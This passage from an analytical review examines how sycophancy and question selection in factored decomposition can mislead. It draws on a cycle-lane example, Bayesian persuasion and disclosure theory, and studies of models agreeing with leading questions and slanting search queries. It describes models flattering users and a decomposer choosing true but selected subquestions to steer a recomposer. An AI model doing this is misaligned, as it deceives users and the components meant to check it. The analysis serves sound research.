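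The three Claude models apparently did the opposite of what the leading question suggested. An ambiguity in the test may explain some of this. If the leading question is "Isn't it certainly not the case?", a model that replies "yes" may mean that it agrees the claim is false, but the score counts every "yes" as support for the claim. The two other tests avoided this ambiguity because the models replied with a letter or a label. In those tests, the Claude models' scores for equally certain leading questions ranged from about 0 to 0.18, with no sign of a strong reversal.

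Some newer models resist certain leading phrases. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* compares older and newer releases in six model families. Newer releases tended to agree less when "right?" followed a claim than when they got a plain question, and this held when letters replaced "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, agreed 39 percentage points less often. But when the user said they had already settled on an option and then asked a plain question about it, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. These were personal choices with no correct answer, such as a name for a cat, so the effect on factual subquestions may well be smaller. If it does carry over, a subquestion that mentions the user's opinion in passing could do more harm with a recent answering model than one that ends in "right?"

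The same experiments show that answers can vary a lot even between plain wordings. Models said "yes" 48% of the time when asked whether an option was the better choice, and 71% of the time when asked whether the user should go with it. This difference may be reasonable, since both options can be good enough to go with even though only one can be better. On Mill Street, "Could the cycle lane have reduced trade?" and "Is the cycle lane the most likely cause of the fall?" are both fair questions, but the recomposer would be wrong to treat a "yes" to the first as a "yes" to the second.

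### Turning a guess into a question

Statements influence a model's answer more than questions do, so it may help to turn the user's guess into a question before a model answers it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each one as a plain statement, as a belief and as a firm conviction, and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these models is current, and GPT-4o was already old when tested. Two grader models scored the responses for sycophancy, meaning flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Scores were close to zero for the questions and 24 percentage points higher for the other versions, and they rose as the user sounded more certain.

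The researchers then had a model convert statements into questions. This reduced sycophancy most when one model wrote the question and passed it to another to answer. Having a single model do both in the same context helped less, but still more than an instruction not to be sycophantic. The two-model version is very close to factored decomposition with one subquestion, so a decomposer that turns "I think the lane did it" into "Did the cycle lane cause the fall in sales?" has probably removed some of the pressure on the answerer.

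Every question in the experiment was neutral, and the rewriting instructions prescribed a plain form without pronouns, so the results don't show that questions in general are safe. A neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with or flatter, so the graders were bound to find less to mark down. The scores measured the tone and agreeableness of a response, not whether it was true. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of rewriting on factual accuracy as something still to test.

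### Imagining the opposite assumption

Bhalla and Gligorić propose a remedy that the answerer can apply to a question that is already loaded. The prompt contains ten worked examples, each with the same five steps:

1. Note what the user's wording suggests, and give a first answer.
2. Say what the answer would be if the wording had suggested the opposite.
3. Decide which side general knowledge favours.
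4. Give the answer that ignores the user's assumption.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

This remedy brought most scores on the contested yes/no questions close to zero. At the highest level of certainty, Llama 4 Scout's average score fell to 0.06 and Claude Opus 4.6's to 0.02. Gemma stayed at 0.37, so it still said "yes" more than twice as often when pushed towards "yes". Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been answering against the push, and the remedy did not correct this, leaving its score at −0.37. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was much less reliable and made Llama more sycophantic.

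A model could also get a score of zero by ignoring everything the user writes. To test for this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 real evidence for or against a claim while it was using the five steps, and its answers still changed in response. The scores can't show whether the answers became more accurate, because contested questions have no agreed answers to check against.

The method needs only the subquestion, so it suits an isolated answerer. It is easiest to apply when the question openly suggests "yes" or "no". "How much trade has Mill Street lost because of the cycle lane?" instead assumes that the lane took trade, and the answerer has to identify that premise before it can reverse it and assume that the lane took none. The GPT-4o results on German politics suggest that identifying the premise is often harder than reversing it.

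### Do models lean towards "no"?

A general readiness to say "yes" may not explain these results. People show this habit in surveys, and psychologists call it acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested five older models for it (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o) and mostly found a tendency to say "no" instead.

The clearest results come from 3,394 English items based on legal texts. In the neutral version, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed. GPT-4o chose the second label, which was usually the negative one, for 37% of the items in the neutral version. When asked a yes/no question instead, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", for 63%.

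Braun used the "Do you disagree?" version, in which "no" meant that the clause was valid, to test whether the models were rejecting the claim or just favouring a word. Four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second label in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" even when it means agreement.

The published counts also fit a different explanation, that the wording made the models more likely to give the negative verdict, whichever word expressed it. In the "disagree" version, "no" corresponds to the first label, so its count is better compared with how often the models chose that label in the neutral version. All five models said "no" less often than that. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first label 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times. Negative verdicts therefore increased in both the yes/no version and the "disagree"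 version. Four of the models also said "yes" to both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" for hundreds of the same items, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for "no". The neutral version always listed the first label first, so a tendency to choose the first option could explain part of the shift.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how a single "yes" or "no" combines a verdict, a preference for a word and a preference for whichever option comes first. In 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features of the reply, and the pattern differed from model to model.

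Other studies do find that models lean towards negative answers. According to *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models give more negative answers to a yes/no question than to a multiple-choice question that tests the same knowledge. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models judging the sentiment of a text tend towards negative judgments and, separately, towards the word "no". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), open-source models endorsed an action 24% of the time when asked whether someone should take it, and 77% of the time when asked whether they should not. A model that answered "no" to about three quarters of the questions, however they were worded, would produce almost the same figures. Among Chinese commercial models, endorsement fell from 37% to 21% with the same change in wording.

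The lean can also reverse within one model. Lachenmaier and colleagues found that, on the direct questions about German parties, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". This suggests a lean towards "yes", whereas the same model leaned towards "no" on English legal texts. It seems unwise to assume which way a model leans if nobody has tested it on the relevant kind of question.

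### What a lean does to yes/no subquestions

Even a fair list of yes/no subquestions can give a slanted result if the answerer leans toward "yes" or "no". The true answer to all six Mill Street subquestions is "yes", which supports the user's view in two cases and counts against it in four. If the answerer wrongly replies "no" a quarter of the time, it will get an average of 1 of the four opposing answers wrong, but only 0.5 of the two supporting answers.

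A wrong "no" can also add false evidence for the user's view, as well as remove evidence against it. If the answerer wrongly answers that sales did not fall on similar streets without a cycle lane, the recomposer receives false evidence that the lane caused the fall. Even when the decomposer has been fair, the recomposer receives an average of 2.5 replies for the user's view and 3.5 against, instead of two for and four against. There is a 68% chance that at least one of the four opposing answers will be wrong.

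A decomposer could also exploit an answerer's lean toward "yes" or "no". "Was Mill Street already losing trade before the cycle lane opened?" and "Was trade on Mill Street steady until the cycle lane opened?" ask about much the same fact. If the answerer answers "no" too often, the first wording helps the user's case that the lane hurt trade, and the second weakens it. A reviewer who looks only for loaded words and disputed presuppositions would accept both questions, but the first is leading for that answerer by the definition used here.

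An answerer's lean towards "no" can just as easily hide a bias in the decomposer. If the decomposer words every subquestion so that "yes" would blame the cycle lane, the lean will partly cancel the effect. The final answer might look balanced only because the two faults offset each other, and that balance would disappear if a developer switched to an answerer without the lean.

A decomposer can reduce the problem by varying which reply supports the favoured answer. This stops a general lean toward one reply from always supporting the same answer, though it doesn't make any single reply more accurate. For an important subquestion, the decomposer can send both wordings to the answerer in separate contexts. If the answerer says "no" both when asked whether trade was already falling and when asked whether it was steady, at least one reply is wrong unless trade had been rising. The recomposer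 should then treat the point as unknown.

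## How true answers to chosen questions can still mislead

Even when every subquestion is fair and every answer is true, the recomposer can reach the wrong conclusion, because it receives only the facts that the decomposer's subquestions elicit. Simple arithmetic shows how much the conclusion from all six Mill Street answers can differ from the conclusion from the two supporting ones.

### The Mill Street calculation

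Let $H$ be the user's view that the lane was the main cause. The *likelihood ratio* of a reply is how probable the reply is if $H$ is true, divided by how probable it is if $H$ is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives, says that

$$\text{new odds on } H = \text{old odds on } H \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose the recomposer starts with even odds. Each supporting answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds, and each opposing answer has a ratio of one half. These are invented round figures. Suppose also that the answers are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether $H$ was true, one answer would be no help in predicting another. The ratios then multiply, and the full set gives

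$$1 \times 2^2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \frac{4}{16},$$

which is a probability of 4 in 20, or 0.2.

| Answers the recomposer sees | Odds on the user's view | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 to 16 | 0.20 |
| The two supporting answers | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two supporting, one opposing | 4 to 2 | 0.67 |
| Two supporting, two opposing | 4 to 4 | 0.50 |

Adding one opposing subquestion, such as whether foot traffic held up, lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.67. A reviewer who checks only for some opposing evidence would accept this set, but the recomposed answer is still that the lane is probably to blame. The decomposer can also pick a weak opposing subquestion. If the answer about foot traffic divided the odds by only 1.25, the probability would still be 0.76. Even an equal number of subquestions on each side gives 0.50, which is too high because four of the six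 facts count against the user's view.

Real answers are rarely independent. The fall on similar streets and the early start of the fall on Mill Street might both reflect a general decline in shopping. If one added nothing to the other, the full set would give odds of 4 to 8, or 0.33, which still counts against the user's view but less heavily. The decomposer can also mislead by asking the same question twice in different words, such as whether shopkeepers report losing customers who drove and whether shop owners have noticed fewer people arriving by car. A recomposer that treats the second "yes" as separate evidence moves from 0.80 to 0.89, even though that answer adds no new information.

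### Why the decomposer has to predict the answers

If a recomposer updates correctly, the choice of subquestions shifts its average belief only if the decomposer can predict the answers. With the figures above, an answer supports $H$ two times in three if $H$ is true and one time in three if it is false. If the recomposer starts at even odds and the decomposer can't predict the answer, a supporting answer and an opposing one are equally likely. The recomposer's belief in $H$ then rises to 0.67 or falls to 0.33, so its average stays at 0.5.

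This is true of any subquestion. If $a$ stands for each possible reply, the average belief after the reply is

$$\sum_a P(a)\,P(H \mid a) = \sum_a P(H \text{ and } a) = P(H).$$

The possible gains and losses always balance. This holds for a set of subquestions as well as a single one. It also holds when the decomposer uses earlier replies to choose later subquestions, provided the recomposer sees those replies too.

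A decomposer can't raise the belief on average by choosing subquestions that nearly always get a supporting answer. "Do any shopkeepers on Mill Street complain about the lane?" might get a "yes" 95% of the time if the lane was to blame and 80% of the time if it wasn't. A "yes" that was likely either way is weak evidence, so it raises the belief only to 0.54. The rarer "no" would lower it to 0.20, and the average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is again 0.5.

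That protection depends on the recomposer giving the "yes" its proper weight. If the recomposer instead doubles the odds for every supporting reply and halves them for every opposing one, its average belief rises to 0.63. The decomposer needs no special knowledge of Mill Street to produce this effect. It only needs to know that shopkeepers complain readily. A decomposer can therefore mislead the recomposer when it can predict the replies better than the recomposer allows for.

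Partial foresight has a partial effect. Suppose the decomposer guesses each answer correctly with probability $r$ and asks one subquestion whose answer it expects to support $H$. A recomposer that assumes the choice was blind ends up with an average belief of

$$r \times \tfrac{2}{3} + (1-r) \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \frac{1+r}{3}.$$

The average belief is 0.5 for a decomposer that guesses at random, 0.57 for one that is right 70% of the time, and 0.67 for one that is always right. The effect grows with the number of subquestions. If the decomposer knows all six answers and picks the best two, the average belief rises to 0.73.

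Language models have probably read enough about shops, roads and supermarkets to guess many such answers, but whether they choose subquestions this way needs to be tested. When one model fills every role, the recomposer has the same background knowledge and could discount replies that were easy to predict. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues instructed their recomposer to defer to the question-and-answer pairs, which discourages this.

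### A prosecutor who doesn't know the result

A decomposer without foresight can't shift the recomposer's average belief, but it can change how often the recomposer ends up agreeing with the user. Suppose it stops as soon as supporting answers outnumber opposing ones, or after six subquestions. It will end with a supporting majority 66% of the time, compared with 39% if it always asked all six. The average belief is still 0.5, because in the other 34% of cases the recomposer's belief falls to 0.18 on average.

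*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far this kind of influence can go. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses an investigation without knowing what it will find, and must by law report the result fully and honestly. This choice includes deciding "what questions to ask an expert witness", so the example is close to decomposition.

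With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it would incriminate all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clear the other 40.

When the judge sees an incriminating result, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge then convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. The average belief has not moved, since

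$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

The judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes at a threshold. An acquittal is equally bad for the prosecutor whether the judge is sure of innocence or only leaning that way, so the prosecutor loses nothing by making the judge certain of innocence in 40 cases and only just persuaded of guilt in the other 60. If the outcome rose in proportion to the judge's belief in guilt, the prosecutor would gain nothing. A recomposer that has to pick one answer is therefore open to this kind of influence. Reporting a probability is safer, unless the user treats anything above a half as a "yes".

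On Mill Street, the decomposer could get a similar effect by choosing a subquestion that easily gets a "yes". "Have any shops lost customers who drove?" would get one almost whenever the lane was to blame, and often when it wasn't, while asking about "most shops" instead might separate the two possibilities well. With the prosecutor's figures, a "yes" to the "any shops" question would raise the belief that the lane was to blame from 30% to 50%. The subquestion is fair and the answer is true, yet even a recomposer that understood exactly how weak the evidence was would change its verdict.

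Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would get a judge who reasons correctly to convict more than 60% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to a recomposer that ignores how the decomposer chose its subquestions. Suppose the recomposer starts out 30% confident in the user's view, and a decomposer that knows all six answers shows it two supporting ones whenever there are at least two. In three quarters of cases, the recomposer ends up 63% confident. If it had correctly accounted for how the decomposer chose them, it would have been 39% confident and rejected the user's view.

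### Reading silence as bad news

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same even if the prosecutor were not required to report the investigation's result, provided the judge knew which investigation had taken place and could verify anything the prosecutor did report. If the prosecutor reported nothing, the judge would assume the result was the one least favorable to the prosecutor's case.

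This reasoning comes from two papers published thirty years earlier. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see the box holds at most 100, and they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. Buyers always assume the worst consistent with the label, so the seller may as well give the true number.

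*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer suspects that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

The same argument works on Mill Street if the recomposer has the list of six possible subquestions and the information that the decomposer could predict every answer and was selecting subquestions to support the user. The recomposer receives two supporting answers. The decomposer would have included a third if one had been available, because it would have raised the odds from 4:1 to 8:1. The other four answers must therefore all count against the user. The recomposer multiplies in a ratio of one half for each of them and gets odds of 4:16, or a probability of 0.2, the same result as if it had read all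 six answers.

Including a token counter-question doesn't help the decomposer either. Given two supporting answers and one opposing answer, the recomposer infers that the three missing answers are opposing and again reaches 0.2. The decomposer gains nothing by leaving anything out if the recomposer makes this kind of inference.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result and the argument from silence require the listener to know different things. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge has to know how likely each outcome of the investigation would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent, and has to be sure of hearing the outcome, but doesn't need to know what else the prosecutor could have investigated. For the argument from silence, Grossman's buyers have to know what the seller could have said and that the seller knew the truth. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to detect withholding,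 which amounts to checking a claim such as "I have reported everything I know."

A recomposer in factored decomposition usually sees only the finished list of question-answer pairs, not how the decomposer chose the questions. Unless something prompts it to check, it will probably treat the list as a fair sample of the facts. An independent list of questions the decomposer should have asked would supply part of the missing information.

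### When silence has an innocent explanation

Telling the recomposer to treat every omission as bad news would be a mistake, because a decomposer may leave out a subquestion when it has room for only a few. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Suppose a decomposer has the answers to six subquestions, can pass on only two, and picks them at random from those whose answers support the user. The two answers the recomposer receives show only that at least two of the six support the user. That is 98% likely if the user is right and 65% likely if the user is wrong. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the user is right is now 0.60.

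The decomposer may also have been unable to predict the answers. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that the argument from silence fails when readers are unsure how much the sender knows. A seller who says nothing about quality may be hiding a defect or may not know the quality. Similarly, a decomposer that left out the supermarket question may have done so because it predicted the answer, or may never have considered supermarkets. The table gives the correct belief for a recomposer that starts at even odds and sees the same two supporting answers in each case.

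| How the decomposer chose its subquestions | Correct belief in the user's view |
|---|---|
| It picked two at random | 0.80 |
| It had room for two, and was equally likely to have picked at random or to have picked supporting answers | 0.65 |
| It knew all six answers, had room for two and picked supporting ones | 0.60 |
| It knew all six answers, had room for six and included only supporting ones | 0.20 |

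A recomposer can't tell from the pairs alone which of these beliefs is right. A developer could help by recording how many subquestions the decomposer was allowed to ask and whether it had seen any relevant documents before writing them.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a disclosure cost rules out full disclosure only if it is large enough to offset what the sender would gain by disclosing. Asking one more subquestion usually takes little extra work, so omitting subquestions is harder to justify when a decomposer stopped at two but could have asked six than when it had a strict limit.

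A recomposer can't notice that a possibility is missing if it has never considered it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models two parties to a contract, one of whom can profit by keeping the other unaware of a possibility. In the Mill Street case, the recomposer might easily notice that no subquestion covers when sales began to fall, since timing matters to almost any claim about causes. It has much less reason to consider a supermarket that its context never mentions.

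### What people and models do with selected evidence

People tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a simple version of the disclosure game experimentally in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

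A reader who notices the gaps can still be misled by giving them too little weight. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a reader who fills each visible gap with a standard value but counts it for less than displayed evidence. The distortion the paper studies persists however small this underweighting is. On Mill Street, a recomposer might correctly presume that all four missing answers are unfavourable, but count each as half an answer. It would then arrive at 0.5 instead of 0.2.

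Models can be very sensitive to which part of the evidence they see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey in London. They split the evidence in each trial into three equal batches and put either the most incriminating or the least incriminating items first. The table shows how often models convicted after the first batch when prompted to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

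| Model | Least incriminating items first | Most incriminating items first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.7% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 46.9% |

These models are no longer current. The shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because a court should convict more often on incriminating evidence if it has no reason to suspect that the evidence was chosen selectively. But since every item came from the same trial record, the experiment does show how strongly the selection can affect the outcome. A one-sided set of subquestions resembles the first batch of evidence, except that the rest is never presented.

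Showing the recomposer evidence for both sides helps only if it uses that evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models question-and-answer evidence on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could choose "conflicting" as a verdict, and the prompt told them not to force such cases to one side. They still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, depending on the model. When Xu asked in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

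Models also commonly make the opposite error. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported conclusions drawn from individually true statements more than 65% of the time. A recomposer with the same weakness could exceed the 0.80 that the two supporting answers justify at face value and treat the user's view as established.

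## Whether models ask questions that favour the answer they expect

A model that breaks a question into subquestions can mislead even when the answers to them are true. This can happen if it favours one conclusion, can guess the answers, and chooses subquestions whose answers support that conclusion. Language models often favour an answer before they reason, at least on easy questions. It is less clear that this affects what they ask, because most of the evidence comes from guessing games and search tools.

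### Leaning before reasoning

Researchers have two main ways to find out what a model would answer before it finishes reasoning. They can interrupt it and make it answer immediately, or train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict five small models' answers to yes/no questions just before the models began to reason. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. For all five models, the probes scored above 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models were probably working out those answers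 as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. This often flipped the final answer, more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A decomposer that strongly favours one answer might similarly include false premises in its subquestions.

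Larger models also settle early on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. When a question mainly required recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before another model could predict it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. People tend to use decomposition for hard questions, so the results on recall may overstate the problem.

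Some models don't settle on an answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small Qwen models worked through school arithmetic problems. On problems they eventually got right, they could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that chooses actions. When the model was three quarters of the way through its reasoning, a probe could predict its decision little better than the text alone could (0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63), but by the end the score was 0.98.

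*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that even a strong early signal doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, swapping in misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, although a probe could predict the original answers almost perfectly beforehand. A decomposer might therefore stop favouring the answer it first expected after a few surprising replies, but it writes its first subquestions before it gets any.

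Search queries are better evidence of what a decomposer does because a query is a kind of subquestion. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every sentence of reasoning and made them write their search query at that point. In 54% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, the query was the same at every point, including before any reasoning. For maths problems with numerical answers, the answer stayed the same in only 8% to 31% of cases.

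An early query isn't necessarily biased, because a good query may be obvious from the question. The measure is also too coarse to detect a change of slant. Datta and colleagues counted two queries as the same if a text-comparison model rated their similarity at 0.9 or higher, so "Mill Street sales after cycle lane" and "Mill Street sales lost to cycle lane" might well count as the same. Still, the result suggests that giving a decomposer more time to think may not change its questions much.

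Models also seem to decide early whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read that decision from the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting the activations flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning.

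### How people choose questions

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. In Wason's 2, 4, 6 game (*On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, 1960), only six of the 29 players found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

The question about livening up a party comes from Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*. They gave 58 students a description of either an extrovert or an introvert, and asked them to pick from a list of 26 questions the 12 that would best show whether a stranger fitted it. Raters had classed 11 of the questions as ones people would ask a known extrovert and 10 as ones for a known introvert. The other five were neutral. The students favoured the kind that matched their description, and did so just as much when they had no reason to think the description was accurate as when they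 believed it came from a personality test. Every student had to choose at least seven slanted questions, but they could have chosen evenly between the two kinds.

In a second experiment, 40 pairs of students held the interviews, and judges heard recordings of only the answers. Interviewees tended to come across as the type the interviewer was testing for. They had been asked to answer candidly, so the choice of questions was enough to create a misleading impression.

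The effect gets worse if the person answering tends to agree. Zuckerman and colleagues (1995), in *Hypothesis Confirmation*, had people question strangers about their personality traits. The questioners mostly asked about features that would be more likely if their hypothesis were true, and the strangers said "yes" more often than "no". Together, these habits produced answers that supported the hypothesis, and the questioners believed it.

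More informative questions made the bias larger, which is surprising at first. Suppose that the true answer to a question is "yes" 70% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if it's false. The person answering turns a fifth of their true "no" answers into "yes". If the hypothesis starts at even odds, the questioner hears "yes" 60% of the time. Taking each answer at face value gives an average belief of

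$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54,$$

when it should have stayed at 0.5. If the question separates the two possibilities better, with 90% and 10% in place of 70% and 30%, "yes" still comes 60% of the time but the average belief rises to 0.58. The questioner gives each "yes" more weight, including the false ones.

An answerer that leans towards "yes" would give a decomposer the same help, but some models lean towards "no".

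### Guessing games for models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's game. Each game started with three numbers that fitted both a hidden rule, such as "all three are odd", and several other plausible rules. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. They tested eight models but counted eleven, because three played both with and without extended reasoning.

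To measure bias, the researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's original experiment, this ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14, which means about one test in eight contradicted the guess, to 0.72.

Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a success rate of 73% and a ratio of 0.66. But extended reasoning helped the three Qwen3 models without making their tests less one-sided.

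| Model | Rule found, without reasoning | Rule found, with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning presumably made these models better at guessing rules or interpreting results, but they contradicted their own guesses less often. A decomposer that gets more answers right does not necessarily ask fairer questions.

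In FalsifyBench, Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories of words as the rules. A model might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier and guess that the rule is "vertebrates" when it is really "animals". As in Wason's game, the guess is too narrow, so the model has to test something that doesn't fit it to discover the mistake. Each of 12 models played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. For models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests fitted the current guess, and the best of these models found the rule in 41% of games.

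This looks like evidence that reasoning does make testing less one-sided. However, FalsifyBench compares models that differ in many other ways, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same three models. Two small models in FalsifyBench, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, also reasoned at length but won fewer games than any of the models that didn't.

Some failures in FalsifyBench also came from considering the wrong kind of explanation. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or the number of vowels. No choice of tests helps much in that case. Likewise, a model that doesn't think of a supermarket when decomposing a question won't ask about one, even if it is willing to prove the user wrong.

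These games are useful because the models made their own guesses, with no user suggesting an answer. But both sets of games mostly use broad rules, which, by Klayman and Ha's argument, makes tests that fit the guess look worse than they would elsewhere. The feedback was also supposed to be accurate, so the models could choose what to test but couldn't word a test to get the reply they expected.

### What search agents look for

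Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, come closer to decomposition because they recorded the queries that models wrote and the results. They invented 200 small collections of documents, each with a question such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In each collection, three first-hand records from the time supported the correct answer, three later accounts supported a wrong one, and the rest were unrelated. The model wrote its own queries, got up to three results for each, and chose which documents to open in full. It was limited to eight searches and openings in total.

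In some runs, the user named the wrong author as their guess, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table shows how many percentage points lower the results were than for the same question without the guess. "Found" means that at least one document supporting the correct answer appeared in the search results, and "opened" means that the model opened at least one of these documents. The last column gives the share of searches that returned more documents supporting the wrong answer than the right one, first without the user's guess and then with it.

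| Model | Accuracy lost | Found less often | Opened less often | Searches favouring the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 40% → 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 38% → 77% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 30% → 42% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 38% → 38% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 30% → 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 30% → 31% |
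| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 32% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 35% → 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 39% → 46% |

Xiao and Yu detected no effect on the accuracy of the last three models. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results were precise enough to rule out a change of more than five points in either direction. They left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

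Luna and Sol are the clearest examples of a user's guess changing what a model asks. Luna's searches found evidence for the correct author in 76% of cases without the guess, but only 20.5% with it. In the 66 cases where Sol opened a document supporting the correct author, it never adopted the user's answer. Its mistakes came from not finding the evidence, which is the failure to worry about in a model that decomposes questions.

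The other models went wrong at a later step. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often didn't open them. MiniMax found them as often as before and opened them nearly as often, but it still gave the user's answer in 45% of the cases where it had opened one. A separate decomposer wouldn't necessarily fix MiniMax's error, because it happens when the model weighs the evidence, which is the recomposer's job in decomposition.

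A model's questions can also be slanted without reducing its accuracy. Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's searches both moved slightly towards the user's guess but still found the opposing evidence. However, a single document was enough to count as finding it, so the results could still be heavily lopsided.

#### Repeating the name

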